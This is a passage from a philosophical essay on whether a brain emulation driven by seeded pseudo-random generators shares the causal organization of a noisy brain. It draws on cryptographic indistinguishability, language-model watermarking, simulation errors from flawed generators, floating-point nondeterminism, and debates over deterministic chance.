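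The streams for different keys must also be independent, because two synapses with related streams would share noise. To look for such relations, Salmon and colleagues interleaved numbers from different streams in at least 89 arrangements and ran standard batteries of statistical tests on each. This came to at least 18,868 tests per generator, and the generators they recommend passed them all.

### How far a seed can go

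No pseudo-random generator can match true randomness exactly. A generator with a 256-bit seed can produce at most 2^256 of the 2^512 possible 512-bit sequences, one for each seed. Its output is always in this set, but a truly random sequence is in it with probability at most 2^256/2^512 = 2^−256. The total variation distance between the two distributions is therefore at least 1 − 2^−256, which is close to the maximum of 1.

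The gap remains after a network has turned the numbers into behaviour, even for the noisy bit. Over 2,000 one-millisecond steps, a truly random noisy bit flips about 200 times, and the chance of fewer than 120 flips is less than one in ten billion. Any particular trajectory with at least 120 flips has a probability below 2^−684. The emulated bit can follow at most 2^256 trajectories, so the truly random bit has a probability below 2^−428 of following any of those with at least 120 flips. After two seconds, the distance between the two distributions of trajectories is therefore within a ten-billionth of 1.

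These distributions assume that someone chooses the seed at random for each run. With a fixed seed, the emulated bit has only one trajectory from a given start. Science News' *The Bias of Random-Number Generators* similarly reports that, according to the physicists Stephan Mertens and Heiko Bauke, the only true randomness in these schemes is in the choice of the seed. The seed is a few hundred bits at most, and the generator stretches it into the ten billion or more numbers of a typical simulation.

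But nobody could observe this difference by trying every seed to see whether any produces the sequence, because a machine that tried 10^18 seeds a second would need about 4 × 10^51 years. Cryptographers therefore ask whether any feasible test would reveal the difference.

### Tests that finish in time

Two distributions are computationally indistinguishable if no efficient test can tell them apart with more than a negligible advantage. A test T takes a sequence and answers yes or no. Its advantage is

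|P(T answers yes to the generator's output) − P(T answers yes to truly random bits)|.

"Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the seed's length. "Negligible" means the advantage eventually shrinks faster than 1 divided by any such power. In its experiments, *Let Watermarks Speak* (2024) uses e^−λ as the negligible quantity, where λ is a number designers raise for more security. For λ = 128, this is about 3 × 10^−56.

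A generator is secure if its output, for a random and secret seed, is indistinguishable from truly random bits in this sense. Turing's digits of π fail, because a test can compute π. Nobody has proved that any secure generator exists. It is easy to check whether a given seed produces a given sequence. If every problem with easily checked solutions were also easy to solve, a test could efficiently decide whether such a seed exists, and no generator would be secure. A proof that a generator is secure would therefore also prove that P and NP are different, which is a major open problem in computer science. Cryptographers have proved that secure generators exist if and only if there are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most believe that such functions exist, since decades of attempts to break the leading candidates have failed.

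If a computer can simulate a network efficiently, replacing the network's noise with numbers from a secure generator leaves the probability of any event the computer can check almost exactly the same. Suppose that a certain neuron fired more than 50 times in the first second with probability 0.30 when the network ran on truly random numbers, and 0.31 when it ran on the generator's numbers. We could then test an unknown sequence by feeding it to the network in place of noise, running the simulation and answering yes if the neuron fired more than 50 times in that second. This test would have an advantage of 0.01, which is far from negligible, so the generator would not be secure.

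The same reasoning applies to firing rates, correlations between neurons, the joint activity of thousands of cells, and spoken answers to questions. It also applies to rare events, so if true noise would cause a seizure in one run out of a thousand, very nearly one seed in a thousand leads to a seizure. Watching many runs from independent seeds helps an observer little, because the advantage in telling the generator from true noise grows at most in proportion to the number of runs.

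The argument compares a program with the same program running on perfect random numbers. Any mistake in the release probabilities will be present in both, so the argument doesn't show that the simulation is faithful to a brain. It also covers only events that someone can check without the seed, which excludes "this trajectory is one of the 2^256 possible ones". Nothing else in the simulation may depend on the seed. If a programmer had chosen the wiring after looking at the generator's output, the network could behave quite differently on those numbers than on random ones. Anyone who interacts with the emulation is also part of the test, so their computing power must be limited.

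The definition describes what happens as seeds grow longer, but a brain has a fixed size. To apply the definition to an actual emulation, we have to assume that the generator passes every test that uses up to a certain number of operations. Suppose an emulation performs 10^18 operations a second for 80 years, which is about 2.5 × 10^27 operations, or roughly 2^91. The limit would have to be at least that high. Standard ciphers with 256-bit keys are designed to resist attacks that need far more operations than this, although their resistance is also unproven.

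### A watermark that only the key reveals

Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir used these ideas to put undetectable watermarks in text from language models. Their method treats the text as a string of bits. The language model gives the probability p that the next bit is 1, and the sampler outputs 1 if a number u is at most p. An ordinary sampler draws u at random, but theirs computes it with a pseudo-random function that depends on a secret key. To keep the same prompt from always getting the same answer, the method first generates some text with true randomness, then uses that text as another input to the function.

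They proved that if the function is secure, no efficient user without the key can tell the watermarked model from the original, even after asking it many questions they choose. The watermark therefore can't noticeably reduce the quality of the text in any way that could be measured efficiently. This applies the argument about networks to a language model.

Someone with the key can recompute each u and compare it with the text. Let v be u where the bit is 1, and 1 − u where it is 0. The detector adds up ln(1/v) over the bits. If the text is unrelated to the key, v is uniform between 0 and 1 and each bit adds 1 on average. If the sampler used the key and the bit was equally likely to be 0 or 1, v is between 0 and ½ and each bit adds 1 + ln 2 on average, or about 1.69. Over 1,000 such bits, unrelated text scores about 1,000 with a standard deviation of 32, while watermarked text scores about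 1,693.

The same text thus looks random to one observer but contains an obvious signal for another. Similarly, an emulated brain's vesicle releases would look random to the emulated person but not to an engineer who knows the seed.

### Wrong answers from good generators

Most generators that scientists use in simulations are not designed to be secure. Researchers have instead relied on statistical tests, which can guarantee little. In a well-known case, described in *Monte Carlo simulations* (1992), the physicists Alan Ferrenberg, David Landau and Y. J. Wong reported that well-regarded generators gave wrong results for the Ising model.

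The Ising model is a simplified magnet, a grid of units called spins that each point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. In two dimensions it has an exact solution, so one can check a simulation's results against it. The physicists used a method devised by Ulli Wolff, which starts a cluster from one spin and looks at each neighbour that points the same way. It adds that neighbour with a fixed probability, using a random number to decide. It repeats this for each spin it adds, then flips the whole cluster.

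According to Science News, Ferrenberg had planned to study the three-dimensional model and tried the two-dimensional one first only as a check. The generator he had chosen gave the wrong answer, while another with well-known defects came much closer. Europhysics News (1993) noted that no one had yet proved mathematically that any generator is random enough for every calculation, and that people had trusted the results mainly because no counterexamples were known.

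Deng and colleagues later repeated the test on a 16 × 16 grid. The exact average energy per spin is about 1.45306 in magnitude. With R250, a popular generator, the result was off by about 0.00095, which is less than a tenth of a percent but 43 standard deviations. With R1279, a related generator with a longer memory, it was off by 4.3 standard deviations. When the researchers added the two generators' outputs and kept only the fractional part of the sum, the error fell to about one standard deviation.

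R250 computes each number from two earlier ones:

x_n = x_(n−250) ⊕ x_(n−103),

where ⊕ compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. Any two of these three numbers look independent, but together they determine the third. Suppose an emulation ran 1,000 synapses in a fixed order from a single R250 stream, with a spike at every synapse on every step, and suppose each released a vesicle whenever the leading bit of its number was 1. Synapse 251 would then release exactly when one of synapses 1 and 148 released and the other didn't, so the three would match independent synapses in pairs but not jointly, like the three neurons in the earlier example.

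Ordinary tests may miss this kind of defect. In *Hidden Errors in Simulations and the Quality of Pseudorandom Numbers*, Vattulainen, Kankaala and colleagues (1993) examined two of the generators from the 1992 study and found no evidence of the bit-level correlations suspected in that study. Mertens and Bauke later explained mathematically why several popular generators fail in cluster simulations. Zeros have a special role in these generators' arithmetic and tend to come in clumps.

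The older generators that passed the 1992 test are not a safe replacement either. *Systematic errors due to linear congruential random-number generators* describes simulations of the three-dimensional Ising model with a linear congruential generator whose modulus was 2^48. One measured quantity agreed with the overall trend at grid size 96 and was off by only 0.2 percent at size 192, but at size 256 it was 21 percent too high, an error of about 170 standard deviations. A generator can therefore work well for a small model and fail for a larger one that follows the same rules.

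Physicists could recognize these errors by comparing their results with an exact solution or a smooth trend. Nobody has an exact solution for a network of cortical neurons, so the best available check is probably to run the same simulation with very different generators. When Ferrenberg and colleagues did this in 2018, the results from the Mersenne Twister and an unrelated generator agreed within the statistical error. They still expected every generator to eventually produce some small bias.

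### What brain simulators use

Brain simulators mostly use the same kind of general-purpose generator. NEST, a widely used simulator of large neural networks, uses a version of the Mersenne Twister by default and also offers two counter-based generators, Philox and Threefry. NEURON, which simulates cells in more detail, also offers Philox. Brian, a simulator written in Python, uses the Mersenne Twister.

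No proof of security covers the Mersenne Twister, Philox or Threefry, even under the usual assumptions of cryptography. The Mersenne Twister is certainly not secure, since anyone who sees 624 consecutive 32-bit outputs can work out its state and predict the rest. According to Salmon and colleagues, it always fails statistical tests for linear dependence. Philox and Threefry pass BigCrush, a demanding battery of 106 tests, but Salmon and Moraes say in *Random123* that they are unsuitable for cryptography. The argument about efficient networks therefore doesn't apply to an emulation that uses these generators.

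Pseudo-random generators may still be good enough despite their flaws. A network that responded to the flaws in the Mersenne Twister would have to combine many random numbers in just the right way, and synapses seem unlikely to do this by accident. But the Wolff method also seemed unlikely to do it. Salmon and colleagues write that passing BigCrush gives "confidence (but not certainty)". BigCrush examines roughly 2^38 numbers. An emulation with 10^14 synapses that each drew one number a second would use that many in about three milliseconds.

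The programmer of an emulation could choose a stronger generator. AES, a cipher that protects much of the world's internet traffic, can be used as a generator by encrypting the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. If a test could distinguish its output from random numbers, cryptographers would regard the cipher as broken. Salmon and colleagues found that on an Intel processor with built-in support for AES, it took 1.7 processor cycles to generate each byte, compared with 2.0 for the Mersenne Twister. Without this support, it took 31. So on suitable hardware, an emulation could use a generator that the security argument plausibly covers and that runs about as fast as the Mersenne Twister.

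### Running it twice

A deterministic emulation should follow the same trajectory whenever it starts from the same state with the same seed and inputs. IBM's TrueNorth chip, presented in 2014, shows that this is possible on a large scale. It has a million simulated neurons in 4,096 cores. Its designers could make a neuron's synapses, firing threshold or gradual loss of charge random, using numbers from pseudo-random generators on the chip.

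IBM also wrote a simulator for ordinary computers, called Compass, that reproduced the generators along with the neurons. In the company's tests, the chip and the simulator agreed spike for spike, although the two machines were built very differently. Signals on the chip could arrive in varying order within a time step, but the neurons added up whole numbers, which give the same total in any order. The chip's noise was already pseudo-random, however. If it had come from heat in the circuits, Compass could have matched the chip's probabilities but not its spikes.

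Most neural simulations use floating-point numbers, which a computer rounds to a fixed number of digits after each operation, so the order of addition can affect the result. In the usual 64-bit format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A program that divides its work among many processors may add in a different order each time.

Language models provide a recent example. In September 2025, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times. The sampler always chose the most probable token, so no random numbers were involved, yet the model gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City".

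Horace He and colleagues traced the differences to the way servers process several users' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch changes the order in which the processor adds numbers, which slightly changes the probabilities of the next token. When two tokens are almost equally probable, this can change which one ranks first. The researchers rewrote the calculations so that the order no longer depended on batch size, and all 1,000 answers then came out the same. The fix increased the running time from 26 seconds to 42 in one of their benchmarks.

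Such differences can affect accuracy as well as wording. Also in 2025, Jiayi Yuan and colleagues changed the number and type of processors and the batch size for a small reasoning model, again with no random sampling. Its accuracy varied by up to 9 percent, and the length of its answers by up to 9,000 tokens.

An emulated brain would probably be at least as sensitive. If a difference in the sixteenth digit doubled every 10 milliseconds, it would grow to the size of the original number in about half a second. To repeat a run exactly, an engineer would therefore have to fix the order of the additions as well as the seed. Otherwise, the emulation is not strictly deterministic at the level of its program, because the load on the server acts as an unrecorded input. This accidental variation would be a poor substitute for a generator, since it starts out far smaller than synaptic noise and nobody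 has matched its probabilities to a brain's.

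## Whether the deterministic emulation has the same organization

When an emulation runs on a pseudo-random generator, its full state at any moment is a pair (x, s). Here x is the emulated state, such as the value of the noisy bit or of every simulated neuron, and s is the internal state of the generator, which the original system lacks. Each pair has exactly one successor. A functionalist has to leave s out of the description to say that the emulation has the same organization as the noisy original, and some criteria for matching automata allow this while others do not.

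### Ignoring the generator

The linear congruential generator from the earlier example has about 2.1 billion states, so a noisy bit emulated with it has about 4.3 billion (x, s) pairs. To ignore s, we sort the pairs into two groups, one with x = 0 and one with x = 1, and treat the groups as the two states of the noisy bit.

For this to be a probabilistic bisimulation, every pair in the first group would need a 0.1 chance of moving to the second. Instead, each pair either moves or stays with certainty. The pair (0, 1) moves because the generator's next number is 0.000008, and the pair (0, 16,807) stays because the next number is 0.132. The 0.1 is only an average, since about a tenth of the pairs in each group move to the other.

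No other way of sorting the pairs would make them match the noisy bit. Two states match only if each label has the same probability of coming next from both. From a noisy bit at 0, the next label is 0 with probability 0.9, but from any pair that probability is either 0 or 1. The splitting procedure for finding the coarsest exact sorting would first separate the pairs by value, then by whether they are about to flip, then by what happens after that. It would continue until each pair was alone, because no two states of this generator produce the same flips forever. The exact description of the emulated bit is therefore a deterministic machine with 4.3 billion states.

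The emulated bit is not even approximately bisimilar to the noisy one. In the behavioural metric with a discount factor of 0.9, the average distance between them is about 0.62, if we treat the generator's successive numbers as independent. A truly random unit with a slightly wrong flip probability, 0.101, is only about 0.009 away from the noisy bit, although the emulation matches the noisy bit's long-run frequencies better.

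### A random tape in place of the generator

An ideal random tape, an endless list of independent numbers between 0 and 1, could replace the generator. At each step the machine reads the next number and flips the bit if the number is below 0.1. Its full state is the bit's value and the unread part of the tape. This machine is also deterministic, and it fails the bisimulation test for the same reason, since the next number on the tape already determines whether the bit flips.

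If we average over tapes, however, the probabilities are exactly right. The bit's past values depend only on its starting value and the numbers it has already used. The next number, U_(n+1), is independent of all of these, so for any trajectory so far,

P(flip at step n + 1 | x0, x1, ..., xn) = P(U_(n+1) < 0.1) = 0.1.

Multiplying these probabilities step by step gives every trajectory the probability it has under the noisy bit's table. This is an instance of weak lumpability, which holds only for certain starting distributions. Here the starting distribution makes the tape random and independent of the bit's starting value. If the tape instead began with a number below 0.1 whenever the bit started at 1, and above 0.1 whenever it started at 0, then at the first step a 1 would always flip and a 0 never would, contrary to the table.

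Charlotte Werndl's *Are Deterministic Descriptions and Indeterministic Descriptions Observationally Equivalent?* (2009) proves much more general results of this kind. Every stochastic process has an observationally equivalent deterministic system, and many deterministic systems have an observationally equivalent stochastic process. Here, observational equivalence means that the deterministic system, when observed, gives the same predictions as the random one. These observations usually reveal only part of the deterministic system's state, as when we see the bit but not the tape.

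Werndl's (2011) *On the Observational Equivalence of Continuous-Time Deterministic and Indeterministic Descriptions* extends the equivalence results to systems that change continuously and to descriptions that scientists use. In some cases the equivalence holds however finely one observes. She concludes that we can't use probability distributions to decide whether to model a phenomenon as deterministic, because the deterministic and indeterministic descriptions give the same distributions. In another paper, *Evidence for the Deterministic or the Indeterministic Description?*, she examines John Winnie's argument that evidence nevertheless favours the deterministic description. The theorems establish that the two descriptions give the same probabilities for sequences of observed labels. This is a weaker match than bisimulation, so the theorems help a functionalist only if the weaker match is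 enough for two systems to share a causal organization.

A real generator has a finite number of states and only approximates the tape. If we start the generator above in a random state, the chance of a flip at the first step is 0.1 to nine decimal places. But right after a flip, the chance of another is about 0.10002, because a number below 0.1 slightly changes the distribution of the next number.

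The emulation matches the noisy bit less well over longer records, because every step of the bit's trajectory rules out some seeds. On average, a step carries about 0.47 bits of information. After 1,000 steps the record carries about 469 bits, so it almost certainly fits only one 256-bit seed. Given that record and the program, the true probability of the next flip is 0 or 1. With a secure generator, no feasible calculation could find the seed, so the bit would still look random to anyone who watched it. But at one millisecond per step, its exact probabilities stop matching the noisy bit's within about a second.

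### Experiments that reveal the difference

Chalmers's conditionals concern what a system would do if it were in a certain state. When an experimenter puts the emulated bit into such a state, the result depends on what else the experimenter controls. In the comparison below, the noisy bit flips by pure chance, and its experimenter restores or sets everything possible.

| Experiment | Noisy bit | Emulated bit |
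|---|---|---|
| Set the value to 1 and let the noise continue | Stays at 1 with probability 0.9 | The same, averaged over seeds |
| Restore the value, use a new seed and rerun | Different trajectories | Different trajectories |
| Restore the whole state and rerun for 100 steps | Same trajectory about once in 400 million tries | Same trajectory every time |
| Start two copies at opposite values, otherwise identical | Agree about half the time after ten steps | Never agree |
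| Set the generator so that its next number is below 0.1 | No such part to set | Always flips |

Resetting x while the generator keeps running reveals nothing, because the experimenter's choice is independent of the generator's later numbers. It would reveal something if the experimenter looked at s first and reset x only when a flip was about to happen. Restoring x alone also reveals nothing.

All the revealing experiments involve controlling s. Someone who thinks the generator merely supplies chance would say that these are not experiments on the emulated system, just as loading a die is not an experiment on how people play a board game. Someone who counts the generator as a part like any other would say they show that the emulation has conditionals that the noisy bit lacks. One can take either view of the molecules in a synapse.

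### The same test applied to a brain

A brain also has states more detailed than its neural ones. Let m be the exact arrangement of its molecules, and n its neural state, including which neurons are firing and how strong the synapses are. Many arrangements m go with the same n, just as many generator states go with the same x. If physics is deterministic below the neural level, each m has exactly one successor. A release probability of 0.1 then means that about a tenth of the arrangements compatible with n, suitably weighted, lead to a release.

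So m is related to n as (x, s) is to x. Each molecular arrangement gives the next release a probability of 0 or 1, and sorting the arrangements by neural state is not a bisimulation. If the emulation lacks a probabilistic organization because its full state fixes every flip, then the brain lacks one too. If the brain's probabilities count because they are right on average, then the emulation's also count, to the extent that its averages are right.

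This parity argument shows only that if the brain is also deterministic, determinism alone can't make its organization differ from its emulation's. The two organizations could still differ for other reasons.

Chalmers's account allows either way of treating the two systems. He says that a system has a causal topology (his term for causal organization) at several levels, and that the one relevant to the mind is "fine enough to determine the causation of behavior". For a brain, he thinks this is probably the neural level or a higher one. But if synapses are noisy, neural states fix only the probabilities of behaviour. If "determine" means fixing exactly what happens, the relevant level might have to be molecular, and an emulation that computes neurons would not reproduce it, whatever its source of noise. If it means only fixing the probabilities, the neural level is sufficient.

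The argument assumes that physics is deterministic at some level beneath neurons, which is an open question. The basic laws are probabilistic on some interpretations of quantum mechanics and deterministic on others, such as David Bohm's. Someone could therefore reply that a brain passes the strict test because its noise comes from real quantum chance, and that a seeded emulation fails it.

However, this reply requires more than quantum chance. Every molecular arrangement compatible with the neural state would have to give the vesicle the same 0.1 chance of release. If quantum events make only a tiny difference within the time step, the chance is near 1 when calcium has already reached the proteins that trigger release, and near 0 when it is still far away. The brain would then fail the strict test even though its physics was indeterministic.

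An example about pea plants in Glynn's *Deterministic Chance* (2010) makes such a tiny quantum chance look irrelevant. Mendel's laws of inheritance give the offspring of a certain cross a 0.8125 chance of not having round, green peas. Suppose the microscopic facts have all but settled that it will have them, leaving only an astronomically small quantum chance that it won't. If the 0.8125 depended on that small chance, removing it would reduce the 0.8125 to 0. Glynn finds this implausible, since Mendel's laws would still give the same probability.

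The reply would work if molecular motion amplified quantum uncertainty enough to erase the differences between arrangements before each release. This is not absurd, since water molecules collide with their neighbours billions of times in a millisecond. But it would have to hold for every source of noise that matters, over the automaton's time step. If it did, connecting an emulation to a quantum device could give it the same property. A supporter of the strict test would then have a reason to change the emulation's noise source, but not to doubt emulation in general.

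### Where a generator differs from molecules

Even if determinism is no obstacle, a pseudorandom number generator may be a poor substitute for molecular noise. It starts from a very short seed, and its numbers depend on one another. A single generator may also supply the whole emulation, and it is not obvious that the generator belongs to the emulated system.

The seed's short length makes a real difference to the probabilities. A typical seed has 256 bits, while the thermal disorder of the water in a brain amounts to roughly 4 × 10^26 bits. If 10^14 synapses each drew a number once a second, and each draw revealed about 0.47 bits, the outcomes would take hundreds of thousands of years to reveal that much information. In the emulation, the outcomes would reveal the whole seed in the first simulated millisecond. A brain also exchanges heat with its surroundings, which keeps adding to the molecular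 details that matter.

But this objection applies only to short seeds, and a deterministic emulation could instead read truly random numbers that engineers had recorded in advance. At 32 bits per number, 80 years of draws for 10^14 synapses would fill about a trillion terabytes, which nobody could store today. An emulation that used such a recording would have exactly the right probabilities on average, apart from rounding, yet it would repeat itself perfectly if someone rewound the recording. Critics who accept this emulation therefore don't object to determinism, and any who reject it need a reason other than the length of the seed.

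Any particular emulation has one seed, and any particular brain has one molecular arrangement at a time, so we also need to explain where the averages come from. One answer is the method of arbitrary functions, which Dmitri Gallow uses to build an account of chance in deterministic systems. A roulette wheel stops on black for some starting speeds and on red for others, in very narrow alternating bands, so almost any smooth spread of speeds gives black about half the time. Gallow takes the probabilities he starts from to be reasonable initial degrees of belief.

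A weak generator can fail this requirement. With the generator above, every seed from 1 to 12,777 makes the bit flip at the first step. If programmers tended to choose small seeds, the first flip would be almost certain, however varied their choices were. A generator that scrambles its seed thoroughly would make the bit flip for about a tenth of these seeds. The frequency of flips would then hardly depend on how people chose, as with the roulette wheel.

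Some programs draw all their pseudorandom numbers from one central generator. An automaton that included this generator would have a component that affected every synapse and that nothing affected in return. A brain has no part like that. Body temperature influences every synapse, but it changes the release probabilities and doesn't pick the outcomes. A programmer could avoid this difference by giving each synapse its own generator and its own randomly chosen 256-bit seed. For 10^14 synapses, the seeds would take up about 3.2 petabytes, which existing data centres could easily store. An experimenter who changed one seed would then affect the other synapses only through the spikes that followed, as would happen if the experimenter disturbed the molecules in one synapse of a brain.

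Giving each synapse its own independently chosen seed also removes the dependence between synapses. But releases at the same synapse would still depend on one another. A synapse with a release probability of 0.1 that drew one number a second would use up the information in its seed after about nine minutes, and its later releases would be a function of its earlier ones. In the brain, changing molecular surroundings prevent this. The generator's quality partly determines whether the dependence matters to the emulated mind. In R250, simple arithmetic connects nearby numbers, and a network could happen to respond to that connection. If the generator is secure, nothing the network could feasibly compute would respond to the connection, so the dependence would exist without affecting any other part in a way that a functionalist could point to.

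Moving the generator outside the system's boundary doesn't fully settle whether the emulation has the same organization, because the generator's numbers then become inputs, like the signals from an unrecorded neighbour. The emulated bit becomes a deterministic automaton with an input, whereas the original was a probabilistic automaton without one.

Placing the source of randomness outside the system still favours the emulation. Two copies of a program could each be connected by cable to a box that supplies numbers, one containing a pseudo-random generator and the other a quantum device. If the boxes are outside the system, everything inside is the same in both cases. On Chalmers's view, mental properties that don't depend on the environment are then the same too, at least while the boxes send the same numbers. The result can differ only if the box counts as part of the mind's machinery, and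 in that case the molecules around a vesicle surely count as part of the brain's. Including one and excluding the other would need a separate justification.

### Chance in a deterministic world

So far, the averages have been enough to describe how often things happen. But one could object that they reflect ignorance of the seed, and that a system without real chance can't have an organization made of chances. Philosophers have debated whether a deterministic world can contain real chance, though their examples are coins, dice, weather and peas rather than emulated minds.

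Schaffer (2007) argues in *Deterministic Chance?* that a deterministic world can't have chances other than 0 and 1. Chance is connected to reasonable belief, possibility and the laws of nature, among other things, and in a deterministic world only a function whose values are all 0 or 1 has these connections. Glynn sets out three of Schaffer's arguments in detail. First, if you learn that an event has a chance of 0.1, you should be 10 percent confident that it will happen, even if you know all about the past and the laws. But in a deterministic world, anyone who knew all this would know whether the event will happen. Second, an event with some chance of happening must be possible given the past and the laws, but in a deterministic world only the actual future is possible given them. Third, chances must follow from the laws together with the past, and deterministic laws yield only chances of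 0 or 1.

Each of these arguments applies to the emulated bit. An engineer who knows x, s and the program should be certain about the next flip, because together they determine the outcome. On Schaffer's view, then, the 0.1 could only describe the uncertainty of someone who doesn't know s.

Glynn replies that chances belong to levels of description. Mendel's laws give the pea plant a chance of 0.1875 of having round, green peas, while deterministic microphysics gives 0 or 1, and these are different chances of the same event. Beliefs about the higher-level chance should take into account the past and the laws of that level, but not the microscopic laws, which carry additional information. Possibility also depends on the level, and Mendel's laws rule out neither outcome. Glynn accepts that someone who knew the laws of every level would probably do best to follow the microscopic ones.

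He also argues that Schaffer's view conflicts with the idea, held by many philosophers, that causes tend to raise the chances of their effects. To tell whether a spike raised the chance of release, we have to compare the chance given a spike with the chance given no spike. If the spike already had a chance of 1, the chance given no spike is undefined, because calculating it involves dividing by zero. In a world where all chances are 0 or 1, no cause would raise the chance of anything. This would be awkward for a functionalist who describes causal roles in terms of probabilities. But causal roles can also be described with Chalmers's conditionals, which specify what would happen if someone put the system into a given state, whether or not it had any chance of getting there.

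In *Emergent Chance*, List and Pivato (2015) defend chance at higher levels with a formal model similar to the one with pairs. They start with detailed states that follow deterministic histories, then group the states and trace the groups' histories. Two detailed histories may pass through the same groups for a while and then enter different ones, so the grouped history branches although the detailed ones never do. These branches can have chances between 0 and 1.

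In one of their examples, a number s between 0 and 1 becomes 2s if it is at most ½, and 2 − 2s otherwise. We record A when s is at most ½ and B when it is more. Starting from 1/7, the numbers are 1/7, 2/7, 4/7, 6/7, 2/7 and 4/7, and the record is A, A, B, B, A, B. Each of the 2^t possible records of length t comes from starting numbers that fill 1/2^t of the interval from 0 to 1. If the starting number is drawn uniformly from that interval, the record therefore has the same probabilities as a series of fair coin tosses. Dividing the interval more finely does not remove the randomness, as long as the number of pieces is finite.

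List and Pivato regard it as a category mistake to ask for the chance of a higher-level event given a lower-level history, because the two belong to different descriptions. The bisimulation condition involves a very similar probability, that of a detailed state moving into a group. But a functionalist can't easily dismiss the condition on those grounds, because implementation is a relation between a system's physical states and its formal ones, so a definition of it has to mention both.

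They also offer a test for whether a probability merely reflects someone's ignorance. It does if the probability becomes 0 or 1 given the complete history so far at the same level. Before a pair of dice is thrown, the chance of two ones is 1/36, and knowing all the earlier throws doesn't change this. After the throw, someone who can't see the dice may still say 1/36, but only from ignorance, because the history already includes the result.

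This test distinguishes the random tape from the seeded generator. With the tape, no record of the bit's past determines whether it flips next, so the 0.1 counts as a chance at the level of x. With a 256-bit seed, 1,000 steps of history almost certainly determine the next flip, if we count the program's restrictions on possible histories among the laws of that level. From then on, the 0.1 counts as ignorance under the test, even though nobody could calculate the next flip from that history. The same problem would arise if List and Pivato's own example were run on a computer. If s had 53 binary digits, each step would remove one, and after at most 54 steps s would be 0 and the record would be A forever.

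Glynn's approach may be more favorable to the seeded emulation, since it derives chances from the laws of a given level. He uses David Lewis's theory that the laws are the statements in whichever summary of everything that happens best balances simplicity, informativeness and fit. For the emulated bit, "it flips with probability 0.1" is simple and informative. Schaffer replies that, in a deterministic world, the basic laws plus the exact initial conditions are even more informative, since they entail every detail. Glynn can doubt that such a summary is simple for a world of molecules, but for an emulation it is extremely simple, just a few lines of program and a seed, so Schaffer's case is stronger for the emulation than for the brain. But Glynn has another reply, that a complete account of one run doesn't tell us what tends to happen in a general kind of situation, such as when a bit is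 at 0.

Bhogal makes an argument similar to that reply, but about explanation, in *Difference-making and Deterministic Chance*. Physical explanations often cite facts that made no difference to the event. Bhogal thinks this is a defect, and that properly explaining why requires a type of deterministic chance. If an emulated neuron fired because a hundred synapses received spikes, most changes to the seed would have left it firing, so the seed would poorly explain why it fired.

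Others reject the separation of levels. In *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, Gebharter (2019) criticizes List's related claim that people can have more than one option open to them in a deterministic world. Gebharter uses a probabilistic model to argue that, given assumptions List accepts, physical determinism makes it impossible to do otherwise at the level of agents too. *Blocking an argument for emergent chance* (2021) challenges the argument for higher-level chance itself.

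Even if List and Pivato are right, chance at a higher level is not enough for a shared organization. They prove that any indeterministic system can emerge from a deterministic one by imagining a fixed book that contains the system's entire history and a clock that advances through its pages. With a suitable collection of books, the grouped histories branch exactly as the original's do. But this machine only replays a recording. It has no rule that produces the next value from the present one, so if someone changed a 0 in the book to a 1, the later entries would stay the same. In the emulation, the random tape contains only noise, and the bit still has to combine each number with its present value to produce the next. A functionalist who follows Chalmers can therefore accept that the emulation shares the original's organization and deny that the book does, although both are deterministic and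 both can have chances at the higher level.

### What each answer has to assume

The disagreement about the emulation is about in what sense the probabilities in its table must hold. Each answer below also requires that the emulation's parts correspond to the brain's and respond correctly when someone changes them.

| Answer | Premise it needs |
|---|---|
| A seeded emulation lacks the organization, and a brain has it | Every detailed state must have the table's probabilities, and quantum chance gives a brain's molecular arrangements those probabilities |
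| Neither has it | Every detailed state must have the table's probabilities, and a brain's molecular arrangements don't |
| A brain and an emulation with a long random tape have it, but a seeded emulation doesn't | Probabilities may hold on average, but they must be exact |
| A seeded emulation has it too | Probabilities may hold on average, and errors that no feasible test could detect don't count |

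The fourth premise seems the most reasonable for a functionalist, since an error that no part of the system could respond to has no causal role. But it makes a system's organization, and so the existence of a mind, depend on what is feasible to compute, which some will find odd. The third premise avoids this but makes the seed's length matter even when nothing in the system's behaviour would reveal it.

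One could also say that the emulation has more than one organization. Chalmers points out that a system usually implements many computations, as his computer does when it runs a text editor and a clock program at the same time. The emulation certainly implements a deterministic automaton that includes the generator, and it may also implement a probabilistic one that leaves the generator out. A brain in a deterministic world would likewise implement a molecular automaton as well as a neural one. To have the brain's mental properties, the emulation only has to share the automaton they depend on. The extra automaton is not a problem unless there is some reason to think it interferes.

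### A proposed comparison with quantum noise

None of these premises implies that an emulation would behave differently with quantum noise. To test whether one might, the physicist Andreas Schilling (2026) suggests an experiment in *Randomness, Quantum Uncertainty, and Emergence*, which has not been peer reviewed. Two identical neural networks would be trained in the same way, but one would get its random numbers from pseudo-random generators and the other from quantum devices based on, for example, radioactive decay or entangled photons. If the second network reliably learned faster or more accurately, that would be a first sign that the source of randomness matters.

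Schilling hypothesizes that an unknown ordering principle acts in complex systems close to chaos, within the limits that quantum uncertainty leaves open. Unlike some earlier theories of quantum effects in the brain, the hypothesis doesn't require many particles to remain in a joint quantum state, which is very hard to maintain in warm tissue. The experimenter could exclude such states by placing the quantum devices far apart and connecting them with ordinary wires. Schilling also expects any extra order in the network to require energy, so the network might give off measurably more heat.

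Schilling's proposal is still a hypothesis, and he reports no results. In a 2025 version, he writes that there is no prior reason to expect the replacement to make any difference, so he thinks a positive result would be striking. He mentions that networks built from memristors, electronic components with some physical randomness, reportedly outperform software networks. But these networks also compute with continuous quantities and work in parallel, so their performance is weak evidence that randomness helps.

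A poor pseudo-random generator can give wrong results without any new physics, as the simulations of magnets showed, so a careful version of the experiment would run the deterministic network with several unrelated generators and many seeds. It would also include a third network that reads random numbers recorded earlier from quantum devices. If this network did as well as the one with live quantum devices, the advantage over the deterministic network would come from the numbers themselves and not from their being undetermined until the moment of use.

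Schilling predicts that over a long time the quantum numbers in a successful network would show patterns that ordinary statistics wouldn't lead us to expect. The quantum noise would then not have the probabilities that standard theory gives it, and an emulation that used those probabilities would get the brain's transition table wrong, even if its own noise were perfectly random. If the networks performed equally well, as standard physics predicts, the result would favour none of the four answers, because all of them allow a good generator to produce the same performance.

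## Replacing random parts one at a time

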